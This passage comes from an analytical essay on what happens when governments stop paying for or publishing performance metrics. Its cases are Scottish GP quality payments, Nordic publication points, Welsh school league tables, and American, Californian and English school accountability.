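| Simple process | Measuring blood pressure | +0.6 | −18.0 |
| Complex process | Screening the feet of diabetic patients | +10.1 | −46.1 |
| Intermediate outcome | Blood pressure below a limit | −0.7 | −12.7 |
| Treatment | Flu vaccination | +3.2 | −2.8 |

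Gains and losses are nearly equal for treatments, which depend least on how carefully a practice keeps its records. Losses are far larger than gains for processes and outcomes, where someone often has to enter a code or a reading before the practice gets credit. One would expect this pattern if much of the loss came from poorer record-keeping.

Another possibility is that payment weakens doctors' own motivation, so that they do less after it ends than before it began. A few studies outside the main QOF data fit this idea. When Kaiser Permanente, an American health provider, stopped rewarding clinics for diabetic eye screening and cervical screening, rates fell by 3.1% and 1.6% a year, and the losses exceeded the earlier gains. Morales and colleagues cite an English scheme that paid for alcohol screening from 2008. Screening did not improve under the scheme, but it fell below its 2008 level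 when payment ended in 2015. None of these studies measured motivation directly, and practices may instead have moved their staff to work that still paid.

### Did care get worse, or only the records?

After both the English and the Scottish results, the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, argued that doctors were recording less but not necessarily providing less care. The BMA negotiates the indicators with the government, so it had an interest in the answer. Andrew Green, of its GP committee, said in Pulse's *GP quality of care declined after QOF incentives were removed, study claims* that the number of patients having their eyes screened, for example, would not have changed. Five years later, Patricia Moultrie, of the BMA's Scottish GP committee, told Pulse that methods of recording measurements such as blood pressure had changed since the QOF ended.

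The objection is strong for care plans. Practices earned the money by ticking a box to confirm that a patient had a plan, without having to show that the plan was complete or any good. The 40-point fall could mean that practices stopped making plans, stopped ticking boxes for plans they still made, or had previously ticked boxes for plans that barely existed. Morales and colleagues consider the change in actual care uncertain, but add that plans take time and that busy practices may well have stopped making them.

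The blood pressure indicator depends on someone taking a reading and entering it in the coded field that the computer counts, though it seems a firmer test than one based on a doctor's assurance. If a doctor types "BP fine, 138/82" in the free-text notes instead, the patient counts as a failure even though the care was just as good.

In 2013–14, 79% of Scottish patients with hypertension counted as controlled, and in 2018–19, 65.2% did. Missing readings could account for the whole fall without any change in patients' blood pressure. For a rough calculation, suppose that in 2013–14, 90 in every 100 patients had a coded reading, which is about the rate Kontopantelis and colleagues found in the practices they studied, and that 79 of those 90 met the target. If the number with a coded reading then fell to 74, and the same proportion of them met the target, the indicator would fall to 74 × 79/90,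 or about 65%.

There is some evidence that readings do go missing. The review article *Chronic kidney disease* cites work by Wilding and colleagues on what happened after the QOF stopped paying for indicators on kidney disease. The share of kidney patients with controlled blood pressure fell from 69% to 61% in a year, and more of them had no reading. This helps the BMA's case only if doctors were still taking readings but not recording them. If they had stopped taking them, care had become worse, because a doctor cannot treat high blood pressure without knowing about it.

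The old scores were not entirely trustworthy either. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that readings used for payment were lower than those taken at other times of the year, and tended to fall right at the target. Removing the money may therefore have made the remaining readings more accurate, as Campbell's law would suggest, but also left more patients without a reading.

Laboratory tests are a better check on the BMA's argument because the results enter a patient's record automatically. In Scotland, the share of diabetic patients under the most lenient glucose limit fell by 5.0 percentage points and the share under the middle limit by 3.4, while the fall for the strictest limit was not significant. From these figures and the treatment indicators, Morales and colleagues concluded that ending payment probably had small negative effects on care itself.

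The English falls were larger. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points in the first year. Glucose tests for people with serious mental illness were 37.5 points lower after three years, according to Pulse. Changes in recording can hardly explain falls of that size, because the results of these tests are recorded automatically. Green also argued that nobody had ever proved that patients needed such tests every year. That may be right for patients whose condition is stable and well treated, but it is less convincing for people with serious mental illness, whose life expectancy is about 20 years shorter than average, mostly because of preventable causes.

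Researchers could settle more of the dispute by linking each patient's blood pressure readings, including those in free text, to prescriptions and hospital records. Morales and colleagues suggest examining prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and first heart attacks among people with hypertension. If Scottish doctors prescribed as before and heart attacks did not rise relative to England, the BMA would be largely right. Prescriptions alone would not be enough, because a patient can stay on the same pills for years while nobody checks whether they work. An independent team could also measure blood pressure in a sample of patients in both countries, to avoid relying on practices' own records.

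Even that would cover only half of what Scotland set out to do. The government also wanted GPs to have more time for patients, and they may have spent that time on problems that no indicator covered. Ho and colleagues found that care outside the QOF was a median of 1.9 points below trend three years after the scheme began, and that patients reported seeing the same doctor less consistently. Ending the payments might have reversed some of this. Morales and colleagues measured what patients lost on the old indicators, but they had no data on care the QOF had not paid for, so they could not tell whether patients gained elsewhere.

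### Publication points in Norway and Denmark

Norway's education ministry used to calculate part of each university's grant from publication points, which the university earned for each academic publication. The ministry stopped doing this in 2025, according to *Academic publishing is no longer part of the funding* (2024), a notice from Kanalregisteret, the national register of journals and publishers. Universities still have to report their publications, because the government considers the information valuable, and anyone can still look up the points.

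Publication points have become advisory for Norwegian universities, but not for all Norwegian research institutions. Independent research institutes and hospital trusts still earn money from their points, according to both the register and *Kvalitet i vitenskapelig publisering* (2024), a report by Det nasjonale publiseringsutvalget, the national committee responsible for the indicator.

Early figures from the University of Bergen (2026) show little change between 2024 and 2025, with 2% fewer publications, 3% fewer points and 2% fewer publications at "level 2", the more prestigious journals and publishers. The figures are preliminary because the national data arrived late and incomplete. Universities had also just moved to a new registration system, which Sikt (2025), the agency that runs the reporting, introduced for 2025 publications. The switch could easily account for a change of 2% or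 3%.

The comparison also starts too late to test the policy. The ministry calculated each grant from figures two years old, so publications from 2023 were the first to earn universities nothing. Bergen's 2024 and 2025 publications therefore both earned nothing. A proper test would run from several years before 2023 to several years after, and would compare universities with the research institutes, which kept their payments. The later years are needed because a paper published in 2025 may report a project that began before anyone knew the payments would stop.

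Denmark went further and closed the publication indicator it had used since 2009, under a 2021 political agreement on how to distribute basic research funding. The ministry awarded points for the last time in June 2021. On 3 December the committee and expert panels that ran the system shut down, and the sorting of journals and publishers into levels stopped, according to Bennike and Melchiorsen's *Development of New Research Indicator at Aalborg University* (2022).

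Within a year Aalborg University had begun building a replacement. Its board still wanted to emphasise publication and monitor research across the university. In August 2022 the university set up what it called a fast-working committee, with members from its four faculties, the finance department, the library team that handles research records and the innovation office. The committee was to propose an indicator that autumn, consult the academic councils, and have it ready for the university's budget from 2024.

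The board set the aims and left the committee to find a formula. The indicator had to show both the diversity and the excellence of the university's research, make sense internationally, allow for differences between disciplines and use responsible methods. These aims conflict, because a number that people abroad recognise has to follow a common standard, while a fair comparison between, say, engineering and history needs separate rules for each. The old national system had used expert panels to deal with such questions, and Aalborg now had to answer them itself.

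After the Danish state stopped using a publication count to divide money between universities, Aalborg planned to substitute a new count at a lower level, to divide money within the university. The national demotion may therefore have changed less than it appeared to for Aalborg's researchers, whose departments depend on the university's budget. Norwegian universities could do the same more easily, because the state still calculates their publication points every year.

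### Keeping the data or ending it

Researchers can tell what happened after Scotland stopped paying only because it collected three more years of data. In England, the central QOF database did not track indicators after they left the scheme, so Kontopantelis and colleagues had to rebuild the scores from patient records. They tried to do this for 11 indicators and succeeded for eight. For one of the other three, a breathing test for new cases of lung disease, their method produced rates close to zero, although the official figures had been above 90%.

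Continuing to collect data does not seem to be enough to maintain performance. Scottish practices knew that the government was still collecting their scores, but the scores fell anyway. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024), a small study in east London, tried to separate the effects of payment and monitoring. In Tower Hamlets, 29 of 36 practices left the QOF for a local scheme that still paid for 33 of the 77 indicators, monitored 23 without payment and dropped 21. The study examined 16 of the indicators. Scores fell significantly on five of the six monitored indicators and four of the five dropped ones, which suggests that monitoring made little difference. But scores also fell on all five indicators that still earned money, so the disruption of changing schemes may have affected all three groups, and the practices had chosen for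 themselves whether to leave.

The same study shows that comparisons between practices depend on which data a government keeps. After the change, practices that had left the QOF reviewed 63% of all their new cancer patients, and those that had stayed reviewed 62%. Without the patients whom practices had excluded through exception reporting, the rates were 80% and 97%, because the practices that stayed had excluded a larger share of their patients. Morales and colleagues avoided this problem in Scotland by counting patients whom practices would have excluded as unsuitable.

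Publication data should be easier to interpret than medical data after payment ends. Researchers can look for an unregistered paper in other databases, but a blood pressure reading that nobody entered is usually lost. Registration may still become less thorough when it no longer earns money, so Norway should check its figures against an outside source before concluding that its universities are publishing less.

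Norway's ministry, unlike Denmark's, could also restore its payments for publications without rebuilding anything. Yet by 2021–22 England's QOF was again paying for all the dropped health checks for people with serious mental illness, even though the central database had stopped tracking them.

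## Ending the publication of school league tables in Wales

In 2001, the Welsh government ended school league tables by no longer publishing every school's results side by side. Pupils sat the same exams as before, and no school lost a payment, whereas Scottish doctors lost a source of income when their scores stopped counting.

The tables had appeared each November since 1992 in both England and Wales. They covered GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. Newspapers turned them into rankings based mainly on one figure, the share of a school's pupils with at least five GCSEs at grades A* to C. No rule penalised a school for a low rank, so formally the figure was already only a published statistic.

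### What Wales stopped and what it kept

Wales took control of its schools under devolution, the transfer of powers from London at the end of the 1990s. In July 2001 it announced that it would stop publishing school league tables, while England continued. According to *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010), the main motive was to offer an alternative to England's "consumerist" approach to public services. A government consultation had also reported that neither teachers nor the public supported the tables. In Tes' *Welsh banding*, David Reynolds, an education professor who later advised the Welsh government, described an insecure new Assembly that wanted quick, popular results and avoided any English policy that seemed unpopular.

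Much of the system stayed in place. Inspectors still visited every school at least once every six years, local authorities still collected the results and questioned schools about them, and head teachers still knew their own results.

The minister also expected schools to print their results in their prospectuses and annual reports. Burgess and his co-authors checked 17 schools in Cardiff and found that 12 had reported their latest five-pass figure. The other five scored significantly below the local average, so parents could find good results more easily than bad ones. However, Tes' *Exam results made public* reported that the government released school-level results for 2000 to 2005 after a freedom of information request.

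### Comparing Welsh schools with English ones

Welsh results kept rising after the reform, but English results rose faster. A before-and-after comparison of Wales alone would have made the reform look harmless. In their 2013 journal article, Burgess, Wilson and Worth used England as a comparison to estimate how Welsh schools would have done had the tables stayed. Their 2010 working paper describes the method in detail.

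The economists first paired each of 193 Welsh schools with a similar English one. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely a school was to be Welsh, given its exam results and their recent trend, its pupils' poverty and ethnicity, its spending, the local population density and the number of schools nearby. They then matched each Welsh school with the English school that had the closest estimate and had not already been paired. They left out areas where more than 10% of pupils attended schools in a selective system.

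The study's "before" group consists of pupils who sat their exams in 2000 and 2001, because Wales announced its decision just after the 2001 exams. The "after" group consists of pupils who sat theirs from 2004 to 2008, because they had chosen their GCSE courses after the announcement.

Finally, they calculated a *difference-in-differences*, the change in Wales minus the change in England. In the table, one GCSE point is one grade in one subject.

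| Matched schools | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, average GCSE points per pupil | 38.7 | 44.5 | +5.8 |
| Wales, average GCSE points per pupil | 38.6 | 42.2 | +3.6 |
| England, pupils with five good passes | 46.4% | 54.7% | +8.3 |
| Wales, pupils with five good passes | 49.8% | 54.6% | +4.8 |

Welsh pupils therefore fell behind by about 2.2 grades. Adjusting for pupils' attainment at 14 and for changes in each school's intake and spending reduces this to 1.92 grades, and the gap in the share of pupils getting five good passes to 3.4 percentage points. Burgess (2011), in *Abolishing school league tables in Wales*, compared the loss to getting a D instead of a B in one subject. The paper expresses it as almost two grades "per student per year", meaning that each year's group of 16-year-olds lost about that much, not that the loss grew by two grades every year.

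The effect varied widely between schools. In the poorest quarter of schools, pupils lost about 3.1 grades, and the share with five good passes was 6.6 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. In the least poor quarter, the estimated loss was 0.7 grades, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Schools at the top of the league tables also showed no significant effect.

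The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The estimated loss was close to zero in 2004, rose to 3.9 grades in 2006 and fell to 2.0 by 2008. Yearly results from the same school tend to be similar, which can make an estimate look more precise than it is. When the economists corrected for this by reducing the data to one "before" and one "after" figure per school, the estimated loss fell to 1.2 grades but remained statistically significant.

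### Pressure without a penalty

Published tables can put pressure on a school because parents may avoid it or the press may embarrass it. The fall in grades after the tables ended did not vary significantly with local competition. It was 1.9 grades in the quarter of schools with the least competition and 2.3 in the quarter with the most. If parents' choices had been the main source of pressure, the fall should have been clearly larger where schools had many rivals nearby. The study also found no significant change in how pupils were spread across schools by ability or poverty, which suggests that few families chose differently.

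Burgess and his co-authors therefore thought public "naming and shaming" was the more likely channel, though they reached this view by elimination and called it speculation. Local officials could still see which schools were doing badly, but head teachers no longer faced the prospect of a bad rank in the newspaper every autumn. This would also explain why the best schools were unaffected, since a school with a strong local reputation and more applicants than places has little to fear from a table. Reynolds thought English tables more likely worked by encouraging parents to shop around for schools, although he pointed out that many Welsh families have only one school within reach.

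On either account, the government removed an influence on schools that was not written in its regulations. A low rank had few formal consequences in 2001, so an official who considered only those might have concluded that schools would hardly notice the end of publication.

### Did pupils learn less?

The strongest objections are that higher grades may not have reflected more learning. The tables gave English schools a reason to enter pupils for easier qualifications and to drill them in exam technique. If these practices produced the gap, publishing the tables did raise grades, but Welsh pupils did not miss out on two grades' worth of learning.

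The economists replied that average points, which the press did not use for its rankings, fell behind by about as much as the five-pass figure, relative to the usual variation between schools. Schools that were only gaming the rankings should have improved mostly on the published figure. This is a good answer to the concern that teachers concentrate on pupils just short of a C, but a weaker one to concerns about other kinds of gaming, because an easier course or more exam practice raises both measures.

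Vocational qualifications that counted as GCSEs are a particular worry because England introduced new versions in 2005, Wales did so only in 2007, and the gap peaked in between. Burgess and colleagues considered the effect negligible, partly because these qualifications supplied just 4.3% of a middling English pupil's points in 2006. But 4.3% of about 44 points is 1.9 points, as much as the entire estimated loss. Only extra use of these qualifications by English schools, compared with Welsh schools, could distort the result, and the economists had no Welsh figures. They found that the gap changed similarly over time in schools with weak and strong intakes, which counts against the explanation, since weaker pupils took more of these courses.

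Harvey Goldstein and George Leckie, also at the University of Bristol, raised another possibility in *Trends in examination performance and exposure to standardised tests in England and Wales* (2016). English pupils may have had more practice at sitting tests, because Wales was also replacing its national tests at 7, 11 and 14 with teachers' assessments. The timing limits this argument, since by the dates in the working paper only the pupils who took GCSEs in 2008 had missed the tests at 14, and the gap had peaked two years earlier. English schools may still have prepared their pupils more intensively for the tests that both countries sat.

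Other policies diverged after devolution. England expanded its specialist schools and academies (state schools run outside local authority control) and pressed schools to meet exam targets, whereas Wales, in Reynolds's words, considered it "a bit vulgar" to mention its own targets. A difference-in-differences analysis cannot separate the effect of ending the tables from that of anything else that changed in only one country at about the same time. The economists could discount some rival explanations, such as the daily literacy hour introduced in England's primary schools in 1998, because they had adjusted for what pupils knew at 14. England's general emphasis on results, which included the tables, is much harder to adjust for.

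An independent test can at least show whether Welsh pupils were learning things that GCSEs missed. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests samples of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Wales does not use it to hold schools to account, and schools are not expected to prepare for it, according to *How did Wales perform in PISA 2025?* (2026) by Senedd Research, the Welsh parliament's research service. When the Bristol study came out, the Welsh government responded by waiting for the next PISA results. Those results, published in December 2010, were worse than the previous round's in all three subjects. Burgess took them as evidence that pupils had not received a broader education in return for their lower grades.

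That is a fair reading, but PISA results cannot show that ending the tables caused the decline. Wales first took part in 2006, five years after the decision, so it has no earlier score for comparison. A national average also cannot separate the effect of ending the tables from everything else that affects schools.

### Banding and its successors

The education minister, Leighton Andrews, described the 2010 PISA results as evidence of "systemic failure", and in February 2011 he announced that Wales would grade its schools. The Bristol research had some influence on this decision. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* reports that Reynolds, by then a senior government adviser, called the research "quite seminal" and said it had helped to prepare for the new system. The university was arguing for its own influence, however, and the PISA results had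 put ministers under pressure anyway. Andrews (2011) still rejected league tables that May, arguing that if they were the key to good schools, England would be at the top of PISA.

He was responding to BBC Wales, which had just obtained school results through a freedom of information request and ranked the schools itself. The government could no longer prevent league tables by declining to publish them.

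The new system, called banding, put every secondary school into one of five published bands. According to Jenkins in *Q&A*, a BBC explainer, officials ranked schools on 11 measures of exam results, attendance and progress, many of them adjusted for poverty. On each measure, a school got from one point if it was in the top quarter to four if it was in the bottom quarter. Totals ran from 11 to 44, and officials divided that range into five equal parts. A school with 37 points was in Band 4, and one with 38 was in Band 5, the lowest.

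Andrews said that banding was "not about labelling, naming or shaming" and would direct support to the schools that needed it. To avoid being accused of ranking schools, the government published the bands but withheld the points, so parents could not tell a school that had just missed Band 4 from the weakest in Wales. BBC Wales soon obtained the points through another freedom of information request and published them, as BBC News' *BBC Wales reveals secondary schools' banding scores after FOI request* reported. Banding partly reinstated the five-pass figure, which now required English or Welsh and mathematics and was again used, alongside other measures, to judge each school publicly.

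Later governments softened the system in stages. In 2015 the government replaced the bands with colours, from green to red, that showed how much help a school needed. Ministers paused the colours during the pandemic, and the Welsh Government (2022) then replaced them with schools' own evaluations and published improvement plans. Welsh inspectors dropped their summary grades at the same time, and inspectors in England later did the same.

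As education minister, Miles (2023) restarted publishing each school's GCSE results, but told schools and local authorities not to use the data in isolation to judge performance or compare schools. The main measure is now a points score that counts every pupil's grades, because the old five-pass measure had encouraged schools to focus on pupils on the border between a C and a D.

It is unclear from PISA scores how these changes affected results. The Welsh mathematics score rose from 468 in 2012 to 487 in 2018, while bands and then colours were in use, and fell to 456 in 2025, after their abolition. But the science score fell between 2012 and 2018, and the later declines followed a pandemic that lowered scores in many countries. Debate about the tables continues. A report from the think tank Onward, covered by Nation.Cymru, lists their abolition among the causes of Wales's poor results. When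 the 2025 scores came out in September 2026, the new education minister, Anna Brychan, promised a plan for literacy and numeracy and ruled out a "knee-jerk response".

Anyone can still look up a Welsh school's results on My Local School, a government website. Starting with the summer 2027 exams, the government will report each qualification separately and stop combining them into overall scores, according to the Welsh Government's *14 to 16 Learner Entitlement Indicators Framework*. The government's principles for using school data include "No single metric can define success", but newspapers don't have to follow them. The Parent Power guide has ranked Welsh schools for 2026, Nation.Cymru reported. From 2027, journalists will still be able to build a league table from the mathematics grades alone.

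## Replacing one school grade with several measures

An institution can also demote a metric by reporting it alongside others, so that no single figure sums up a school. American states have done this with test scores and England has done it with inspection grades. English health officials have proposed something similar for hospital emergency departments. But a government that wants to help its weakest schools must decide which ones they are, and the rule it uses combines the separate measures into a single judgment again.

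### How No Child Left Behind turned scores into sanctions

The No Child Left Behind Act took effect in American schools in 2002–03. It required states to test all pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) and once in high school. States defined "proficient" themselves, but their targets had to reach 100% proficiency by 2013–14. To make "adequate yearly progress", a school had to meet the targets for its pupils as a whole and for each sizeable group, such as poor pupils, English learners and pupils with disabilities.

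The penalties grew with each year of failure, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *National Assessment of Title I* (2008). After two years in a row, pupils could transfer to another school. After a third, the school's low-income pupils could get outside tutoring. After a fourth, the district took "corrective action," and after a fifth it had to start planning to restructure the school.

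The law did include other measures, such as graduation rates, but states could use them only to add schools to the failing list, not to take any off, as Education Week's *In Summary* (2002) explained. To pass, a school had to meet every target. If a school had eight groups of pupils, each with a target in each of two subjects, and an independent 95% chance of meeting each target, it would meet all 16 only 44% of the time (0.95^16).

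Penalties like these encourage *teaching to the test*, which means preparing pupils for the questions that usually appear on a particular test, at the expense of the rest of the subject. In a 2005 study, the economist Brian Jacob examined this practice in Chicago, which had introduced its own penalties in 1996. The city held back pupils who scored too low on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills and put schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached the national norm. Scores on that test rose sharply, compared both with their earlier trend and with other large Midwestern cities. Younger pupils also took a low-stakes state test, but the policy did not raise their scores on it.

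If the pupils had improved in reading and mathematics generally, both scores should have risen. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the Iowa test and from pupils trying harder. Teachers also shifted time away from science and social studies, which carried lower stakes.

Penalising schools for low scores can still produce some real learning. In 2011 Jacob and Thomas Dee evaluated No Child Left Behind using the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of samples of pupils that has no consequences for their schools. They compared states that had already penalised schools for low scores with states where the law introduced penalties. Mathematics scores improved more in the states where penalties were new, especially among fourth-graders, but reading scores did not.

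### What the 2015 law kept

By 2011 nearly half of American public schools were missing their yearly targets, and the law required all pupils to be proficient within three years. The Obama administration began offering states waivers from the law. Klein (2015) reported that 42 states and the District of Columbia had one by April 2015. The waivers eased the pressure on schools, but in return states had to agree to conditions, including evaluating teachers partly by the growth in their pupils' scores on the same tests.

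Congress replaced the law in December 2015 with the Every Student Succeeds Act, which dropped the deadline for full proficiency and most of the prescribed penalties. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 20—Education*, still requires states to:

- test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school, and in science three times;
- calculate proficiency as if at least 95% of pupils had taken the tests, so that a school gains nothing by keeping many weak pupils at home;
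- give the academic indicators, taken together, "much greater weight" than measures such as school climate or pupil engagement;
- identify, at least every three years, the lowest-performing 5% of schools that receive federal money for disadvantaged pupils, and every high school where a third or more of pupils fail to graduate.

The academic indicators include graduation rates and progress in learning English, so test scores need not make up most of a school's rating. States also choose what happens to a school on the list. The school must have an improvement plan, and if it does not get off the list within a period of up to four years, the state must take "more rigorous" action of its own design.

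Tests therefore went from something close to an automatic rule to a weighted part of a formula, with fewer penalties attached, but they did not become advisory. The law also replaced a fixed standard, which every school could in principle have met, with a ranking that requires each state to name a bottom 5% even if all of its schools improve.

### California drops its index

California went further than most states in trying to avoid a single rating. A 1999 law created the Academic Performance Index, which scored every school from 200 to 1,000 on test results alone, with a target of 800. Hough and Kirst write in *California's Dashboard Data Will Guide Improvement* that the index became the "coin of the realm". They found it unclear why the target was 800, even though Kirst was president of the state board of education when it gave up the index.

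According to the California Department of Education, a new school funding law in 2013 required the board to build a system around ten priority areas, which defined quality more broadly than any one index. In March 2015 the board voted unanimously to suspend the index for that school year, as CSBA's *State Board takes action on accountability, assessment* (2015) reported, and it never brought the index back. At the time, pupils were about to take a new test for the first time, and KQED's *California suspends school grades for first year of Common Core test* quotes a parents' representative who wanted a delay because the information would not yet be clear and solid.

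Its replacement, the California School Dashboard, gives a school a separate colour for each of several measures, including English, mathematics, suspensions and graduation. Each colour depends on the current result and the change since the previous year. In the California Department of Education's example grid, a school with "low" results is orange if they hold steady and yellow if they improve. A school with "very low" results is orange if they improve and red otherwise.

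The state decided against an overall colour. Ed Trust–West (2017), an advocacy group, complained that this would make schools hard to compare. It also noted that California planned to use combinations of red and orange to find the bottom 5%, as federal law required.

### How the colours become one verdict again

The California Department of Education now applies four rules, in order, to identify "low performing" schools. A school qualifies if:

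1. all its indicators are red;
2. all but one are red;
3. it has at least five indicators and most are red; or
4. all its indicators are red or orange.

Here is how the rules would treat three invented high schools:

| Measure | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Red | Red | Red |
| Mathematics | Red | Red | Orange |
| Progress of English learners | Red | Red | Orange |
| Graduation | Red | Orange | Orange |
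| Suspensions | Green | Green | Orange |
| College and career readiness | Blue | Blue | Orange |
| Low performing? | Yes (rule 3) | No | Yes (rule 4) |

Ash and Birch differ by one step on one measure, yet only Ash is "low performing". The cutoff has moved from 800 on the index to the border between red and orange on whichever measure is decisive. Cedar makes the list with one red rating, while Birch has three and does not. Whether that is right depends on whether a good suspension record should offset poor mathematics results, and the rules settle this without anyone examining the school.

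To get off the list, a school must stop meeting the entry rules and improve on at least one of its weakest measures. In 2023, a gain of 0.1 points in English or mathematics was enough to meet the second condition, according to the California Department of Education.

School districts qualify for state help under separate criteria. Under the early rules, a district qualified if a group of its pupils was rated red in two categories. CalMatters (2018) found that about a third of the state's roughly 1,000 districts had at least one low-performing group that would get no extra help. A group could have some of the worst test scores in California and still get no extra help because its ratings in other categories were better.

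After the pandemic the rules had the opposite problem and flagged a very large share of districts. In July 2026 the state board decided that a district should qualify for assistance only if the same group is red on the same two indicators in three consecutive dashboards, according to CSBA's *State Board of Education finalizes new assistance criteria*. Neither indicator has to be academic. Some members of the public worried that the new rule would catch too few districts. Linda Darling-Hammond, the board's president, replied that the number of districts would grow as the state added measures.

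Six indicators form 15 possible pairs, and eight form 28, so each added indicator gives a district more ways to be rated red on two of them. An extra measure can therefore make a system stricter, even if officials add it to give a fuller picture.

### What happened to learning and teaching time

In a 2007 survey by the Center on Education Policy, 62% of districts reported spending more time on English or mathematics in elementary schools since No Child Left Behind began, and 44% reported cutting time for other subjects or activities. There is little sign that schools restored that time when the penalties eased. In national teacher surveys by Horizon Research, science instruction in kindergarten to grade 3 averaged 19 minutes a day in 2012 and 18 in 2018, while in grades 4 to 6 it rose from 24 minutes to 27. Schools still had to test reading and mathematics every year, which may be why so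 little changed.

The average NAEP mathematics score for eighth-graders fell from 285 in 2013 to 282 in 2019 and 274 in 2024. Supporters of strict accountability point out that scores stopped rising soon after the waivers began, and that the weakest pupils lost the most ground. This pattern fits their argument, because No Child Left Behind had forced schools to watch those pupils' results.

Sceptics have several other explanations, including smartphones, cuts to school budgets after the 2008 financial crisis and school closures during the pandemic. American adults' literacy scores also fell between 2017 and 2023, which school accountability can hardly explain. Most of the eighth-grade decline came after 2019, a period that includes the school closures, though weaker accountability might have slowed the recovery.

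The evidence cannot settle the dispute, because nearly every state got a waiver within a few years and no comparable group kept the old rules. Researchers studying the end of Welsh league tables could at least compare Wales with England. I would read the American figures differently if the early decline had been large, but many small causes could explain a drop of three points over six years.

### New waivers in 2025 and 2026

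The Trump administration used the same poor results to argue for looser rules. The US Department of Education's July 2025 letter inviting states to apply for waivers opened with the 2024 NAEP scores and said federal requirements often hindered states' efforts, according to Husch Blackwell's *Iowa Every Student Succeeds Act Waiver Approved by U.S. Department of Education*.

Iowa's waiver in January 2026 and Louisiana's in May mostly concerned spending. Indiana's waiver, in June, was the first from the Trump administration to change how a state rates schools. The U.S. Department of Education (2026) exempted Indiana's high schools from the "much greater weight" rule. Stone and Sawchuk (2026) reported in *Trump Admin. Issues Broadest Waiver Yet on School Accountability, Funding* that the state will base 10% of a school's rating on graduation, 10% on standardised tests and 80% on other factors,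 and then give the school a grade from A to F.

If each part is scored out of 100, a 20-point drop in a school's test score would lower its total by 2 points, and a 2.5-point gain on the other factors would make up the loss. Tests have more influence than this suggests, because the other factors can include exams in biology and US government, a point the department relied on in its approval. But those factors also include completed courses, and EdTrust's *Approval of Indiana Waiver Abandons Federal K-12 Education Law* objected that schools control who passes a class and so have a reason to inflate grades. Campbell's law supports the objection, since Indiana has moved the stakes to measures that are easier to manipulate than a state test. Indiana has also kept the single letter grade, so parents will still see one overall rating.

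Other states wanted to change the tests themselves. Idaho asked to let high school pupils choose among tests that included college entrance exams and a military aptitude test (Klein, 2026, *In 'Returning Education to the States,' How Far Will Trump's Ed. Dept*). Alabama wanted every pupil to take a career-readiness test alongside the ACT, a college entrance exam. Petrilli, in *Should the feds reject Idaho's and Alabama's waiver requests?*, proposed that Alabama keep those two tests to advise pupils and measure readiness, and use a different exam to judge proficiency.

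The department refused a narrower request from Washington, DC, to pause its school ratings. The city was changing its tests and would have no reliable measure of pupils' growth for a year. In *ESSA Waivers Done the Right Way*, Jennings (2026) supported the pause on behalf of EdTrust, which opposed Indiana's waiver. After the refusal, the city's education office, OSSE (2026), announced that the city would identify its weakest schools in December 2026, a year ahead of schedule, while it still had growth data. California had suspended its index in similar circumstances in 2015.

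### England ends the one-word grade

Inspectors from Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, used their judgement rather than a formula to give each school a single grade: outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. An inadequate grade could end a head teacher's career, and it forced a council-run school to become an academy.

In January 2023 Ruth Perry, a head teacher in Reading, killed herself while waiting for Ofsted to publish a report that cut her school's grade from outstanding to inadequate. A coroner found that the inspection had contributed to her death. The government ended overall grades in September 2024, though inspectors continued to grade separate areas of a school's work. Report cards followed on 10 November 2025, with grades for at least six areas, including achievement, behaviour and inclusion, on a five-point scale from "urgent improvement" to "exceptional".

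*Ofsted's proposals still need significant work* (Julius and Wheater, 2025) describes reducing the strain on school leaders as the main reason for the overhaul. Teaching unions doubted that more grades on a longer scale would achieve this, and the school leaders' union NAHT took legal action against the plans. After a consultation, Ofsted renamed the grades and cut the number of graded areas (Whittaker, *Ofsted report cards*). But it rejected calls to stop grading altogether, attributing them to a "small but vocal minority" (Ofsted, 2025).

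Parents were much keener than teachers. Chantler-Hicks's *Ofsted report cards verdict* reported that in a poll of more than 800 parents, 65% preferred the proposed cards and 16% preferred the old system. Both reactions make sense, because a parent choosing a school gains from more detail, while a head teacher now has six or more published grades to worry about.

Evidence on how the cards work is still thin. Ofsted tried them in 115 schools and described the response as encouraging in *Our renewed inspection framework* (2025), but it was assessing its own reform. In 2025–26 it received 220 complaints about 4,640 school inspection activities, according to Education Business' *Ofsted releases first annual report since new framework*. That rate of about 5% is weak evidence of whether the grades are accurate, and weaker evidence of whether head teachers are under less strain. The University of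 Birmingham's *Ofsted Report Cards* suggests that the cards could make inspection results clearer, but that fear and compliance for show had become entrenched over 15 years and needed attention first.

The weakest schools still receive one overall judgement, despite the new report cards. Ofsted's guidance for inspections from September 2026 keeps "categories of concern", including special measures. By law, a school needs special measures if it fails to provide an acceptable education and its leaders have not shown that they can improve it. A school's old one-word grade also remains on Ofsted's website until its next inspection, according to School Atlas' *New Ofsted Inspection Judgements 2026*, so parents will be comparing old grades with new report cards for some years.

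Newspapers and school-search websites could easily build their own overall grade by scoring each area from 1 to 5 and taking the average, though there is little evidence that they have. A school at the middle grade in all six areas would average 3, and so would a school that was exceptional in three areas and in need of urgent improvement in the other three.

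## Relaxing and replacing a hospital waiting-time target

English health officials spent four years testing a set of measures to replace a single one, the share of emergency patients whose hospital visit ends within four hours, but ministers kept the original measure. It had already survived two attempts to weaken it. Hospitals gamed the four-hour target, but the most thorough study of it found that it also saved lives, so anyone who wanted to demote it had to consider what patients might lose.

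### The limit and its penalties

The rule gives NHS hospitals in England four hours from a patient's arrival in accident and emergency (A&E) to admit the patient to a ward, transfer them elsewhere or send them home. The four hours include examination and treatment as well as waiting. The government announced the policy in 2000 and from 2004 expected hospitals to meet the limit for 98% of patients.

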